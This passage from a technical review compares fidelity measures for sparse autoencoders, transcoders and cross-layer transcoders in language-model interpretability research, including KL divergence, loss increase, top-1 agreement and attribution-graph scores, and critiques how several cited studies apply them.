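*Gemma Scope* reports the loss increase in nats, without rescaling it. The team evaluated each SAE on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million positions, excluding padding and the markers for the start and end of a text. This sample is large enough to measure the small loss increase of a good SAE. If the KL divergence were 0.01 nats and the positions were independent, the standard error of the loss increase would be about 1% of its value. The text came from the same distribution as the pretraining data for Gemma 1, the previous generation of models, so the loss increase for the base models was probably close to the KL divergence.

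SAEBench also covers some of the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, so one paper can report loss increase and the other loss recovered for the same SAE. Converting between the two measures requires the loss under zero ablation.

In 2025, Google followed this release with one for its Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release also includes CLTs for the two smallest models. Users can therefore replace all the MLPs of a Gemma 3 model at once or splice in one component at a time.

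Shabalin and Piotrowski did this and measured the KL divergence. They found that the Gemma 3 transcoders had higher KL divergences than Llama and Qwen transcoders with a similar L0, and attributed the difference to an unusual feature of Gemma 3, which normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. KL divergences from different model families are therefore hard to compare even when the researchers, the text and the method are the same.

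### Circuit-tracing tools

Ameisen and colleagues use top-1 agreement to test their full replacement model, the one without error terms. They use KL divergence more narrowly, to measure how much the model's outputs on 20 prompts changed when they removed each feature in turn. A feature's estimated influence in the circuit diagram predicted this divergence better than its activation strength did.

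They also introduced two scores for the diagrams, which they call attribution graphs. Each graph's nodes are the input tokens, active features, reconstruction errors and possible output tokens. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens through features rather than to an error. The completeness score gives partial credit for each node whose inputs are mostly features or tokens.

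Suppose a graph is a single chain from an input token through two features to the output, and each of the three steps gets 90% of its input from the previous step and 10% from an error. The replacement score is 0.9³, or 73%. The completeness score is higher because it counts each step separately.

Neither score is a substitute for KL divergence or loss increase. Researchers compute both scores on the local replacement model, whose error terms make its output match the original model's exactly. The scores measure how much of the graph depends on those error terms, but not how much the output would change without them. They also use the absolute size of each influence, so two errors that cancel count as much as two that add up.

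The replacement score also tends to be higher for graphs with shorter paths, because there are fewer steps at which errors can enter. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone", a CLT and a set of single-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path length was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with the single-layer transcoders. Some of a CLT's advantage on this score may therefore come from merging steps that the original model performs separately. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this merging can make a CLT unfaithful to the original model's mechanism.

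Later tools have adopted these scores. Draye and colleagues trained CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B and report explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 (an FVU of 0.2 to 0.3), a replacement score of 0.8 and completeness of 0.95. They present these figures as evidence that their library reproduces the behaviour of earlier, closed-source CLTs. The figures support that claim for reconstruction and graphs, but they don't show how well either model would predict text without its error terms. They also tried training directly on the replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

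The library builds its graphs with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). Its documentation for version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer* explains how to compute a graph, display it, and change features to see the effect on the output. It doesn't describe a test of the whole replacement model on a body of text, so users who want a KL divergence or a loss increase have to write that test themselves.

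### Top-1 agreement of 50% and 98.7%

Ameisen and colleagues report 50% agreement for their largest CLT, measured on randomly sampled tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

The confidence limit makes the test harder. When the original model gives a token 99% probability, every other token is far less likely, so even a fairly poor replacement will usually predict the same one. Dropping the incorrect predictions probably makes the test easier, since wrong answers tend to change more easily, as they did in quantised models.

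The net effect depends on numbers that the paper doesn't give. In this illustration, only the 50% is real:

| Original model's prediction | Share of ordinary text | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, confidence above 80% | 30% | 95% |
| Correct, confidence below 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Incorrect | 50% | 35% |

Agreement over all the text would be 56%, or 61% if agreement on the incorrect predictions were 45%. So the published figure is probably lower than agreement on ordinary text, but perhaps not by much.

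The filter also changes what top-1 agreement measures. On tokens that the original model gets right, agreeing with it is the same as predicting the true next token. The 50% is therefore also the replacement model's accuracy on those tokens, and it doesn't measure whether the replacement reproduces the original's mistakes.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports much higher agreement, 98.7% (148 of 150 prompts), for transcoders that replace every MLP in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two figures come from different models and different kinds of transcoder, but the prompts are probably a bigger reason not to compare them.

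The agent-memory prompts leave the model with few reasonable choices. In one of the three tasks, the model has to continue JSON with ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. In another, it answers a question from memories included in the prompt. Many of these predictions are probably the near-certain kind that Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left out.

It is also unclear whether the 98.7% was measured on a replacement model without error terms. The researchers traced circuits in a local replacement model, where an error term corrects each transcoder's output, and they don't say in describing the fidelity test whether they removed these terms. If they left them in, near-perfect agreement was guaranteed.

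Some of the results fit that explanation. The study's average KL divergences are close to what rounding alone can produce. The sparser transcoders also did as well as the others or slightly better, although one would normally expect fewer active features to reduce fidelity. That comparison is weak evidence because the sparser transcoders were for different model sizes. Easy prompts could also produce very high agreement, so these results don't settle the question.

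The study found no causal circuit for extracting facts in the smallest model, and it cites the 98.7% figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. That argument holds only if the test ran without error terms.

### Does the choice of measure change rankings?

The best evidence that KL divergence and loss increase rank SAEs similarly comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that squared error has a power-law relationship with each of them. Write E for the squared error. If

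KL = a × Eᵇ and ΔCE = c × Eᵈ

then eliminating E gives

ΔCE = c × (KL/a)^(d/b)

When b and d are both positive, ranking the SAEs on these curves by KL divergence gives the same order as ranking them by loss increase, even if the two measures' values are quite different.

This covers only SAEs of one design that have the same L0 and differ in size. Real SAEs also scatter around a fitted curve, so two with nearly equal KL divergences could rank in the opposite order on loss. Gao and colleagues report that the relationship can fail to hold when they change the number of active features after training. A new design could also shift one curve more than the other. At least the loss curve does shift with design, since it is lower for SAEs that keep only the k strongest features.

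The two measures mostly agree in other studies that report both, such as wesg's comparison with random errors and Gupte and colleagues' scores for Gemma 2 2B.

There are small exceptions. The two measures rank Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's SAEs at layers 24 and 28 of Llama-3-8B in opposite orders, but both SAEs are poor and the differences are small. The two scores also moved in opposite directions when Gupte and colleagues pruned a model, but that comparison used the same SAE on a changed language model.

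There appears to be no published case in which KL divergence and loss increase clearly rank two competing SAE or transcoder designs differently on the same model and text. This is only moderately reassuring, because few papers publish both numbers for competing designs, and most of those that do use base models on web text, where the two measures should be close anyway. The rankings are more likely to differ in a chat model, where an SAE that moved the predictions towards the base model's could have a smaller loss increase than a more faithful SAE but a larger KL divergence.

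Rankings depend much more on the choice between reconstruction error and an output measure than on the choice between KL divergence and cross-entropy increase. In *Gemma Scope*, SAEs on the residual stream consistently raised the loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, although FVU was roughly comparable at all three sites. The team's explanation is that one MLP's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so even a large relative error in that output is a small error in the stream.

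Rankings can change again when researchers test whether the features are useful. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn increasingly large nested sets of features, did slightly worse than other designs on the standard fidelity measures. But they had the best scores on five of the eight metrics, including tests of whether features keep concepts separate. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that an SAE needs a good balance of sparsity and fidelity, but that this balance is not sufficient.

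Two of those five metrics, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, have since come into question. Chanin, one of the SAEBench authors, checked the benchmark's quality metrics in three ways: rerunning them on the same SAE with new random seeds, comparing their scores with the ground truth for synthetic SAEs, and testing whether they could distinguish stages of training. The two metrics each failed more than one of these checks at their usual settings, and Chanin recommends against using them. The case for Matryoshka SAEs therefore depends more on the other three metrics and is somewhat weaker than it first appeared.

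### Neurons against transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski provide the clearest recent example of a ranking that depends on the measure. They asked whether transcoders are necessary, or whether researchers could build equally good replacement models from an MLP's own neurons.

They made the MLPs sparse by keeping only the most active neurons at each token, typically about 50, and setting the rest to zero. They counted each neuron as two features because it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. On Gemma 3 4B, this pruning did badly on both measures. The FVU was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. They think the likely cause is the normalisation after each MLP.

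They then trained a linear map to correct each pruned MLP's output. For Gemma 3 4B, this map is a 2,560 by 2,560 matrix, or about 6.6 million weights per layer. With the correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still a substantially higher FVU. The lower KL divergence held across the models they tested. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture improves reconstruction without being relevant to the model's behaviour.

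The KL comparison favours the neurons, because their linear correction was trained on a mixture of FVU and KL divergence. The correction's training text and the evaluation text both came from FineWeb. The transcoders received no such correction. A short KL finetune like Karvonen's would probably narrow the gap and might close it. The comparison would be fairer if the transcoders had the same linear map, or if the neurons' map were trained on FVU alone.

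The neurons' disadvantage on FVU also depends on the correction. Shabalin and Piotrowski added a skip connection, a second linear map directly from the MLP's input to its output. Across models, the transcoders' FVU was between that of neurons with and without this connection, so neurons with it generally did better on both measures. But the skip connection is dense, so some of the computation no longer passes through sparse features.

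This part of the experiment supports their conclusion better than the comparison with transcoders does. Every version of the correction trained on the same mixture of objectives. At least in these models, the additional terms improved reconstruction, lowering the FVU, but did not improve predictions as measured by KL divergence.

They also report evidence that doesn't involve KL training. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, pruned neurons with no correction matched the MLP's Jacobian (the sensitivity of its output to its input) at least as well as the transcoders did. At layer 22, the transcoder's similarity to the MLP's Jacobian was about 0.3. Using only the transcoder features that closely resembled individual neurons gave the same similarity, while using the remaining features gave about 0.05. Pruned neurons have an advantage on this test because they are part of the MLP, but that does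 not as easily explain the difference between the two groups of transcoder features.

The graph scores gave a different ranking. At an L0 between 10 and 100, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the pruned neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski group the replacement score, despite its name, with FVU as a measure of reconstruction, and use "replacement" only for KL divergence and top-1 agreement. This makes sense because the score depends on the size of the error terms, not on what the model would predict without them.

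They did not report the loss increase, so the experiment doesn't show that it and KL divergence give opposite rankings. These were base models on web text, so the loss increase would probably have been lower with the corrected neurons too.

### Why each measure persists

Conmy used loss recovered mainly because it allows new SAE results to be compared with those of older papers. Chen and colleagues trained on KL divergence but reported the loss increase, which is similarly easy to compare with the values that *Gemma Scope* had already published for its SAEs.

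The extra storage or compute needed for KL divergence matters most when there are many components to test. For the *Gemma Scope* evaluation, saving the original model's losses for reuse takes about 8 megabytes, compared with about 2 terabytes for its full output distributions. Running the original model again for each of the release's more than 2,000 SAEs would also take considerable compute in total. For someone testing a single replacement model, the extra storage or compute is trivial.

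The remaining reason is that researchers are asking different questions. SAE developers often want to know how much information useful for prediction the SAE loses, and the loss increase measures this fairly directly. The loss increase is also the natural input to the compute-equivalent scores that Gao and colleagues prefer.

Researchers who trace circuits usually want to explain what a model does on particular prompts, including prompts they have written themselves. Such a prompt may have no true next token, and without one they can't compute the loss. KL divergence and top-1 agreement need only the two models' predictions. Top-1 agreement also suits a circuit that explains one output token, because a replacement model that predicts a different token is of little use for explaining why the original model predicted its token.
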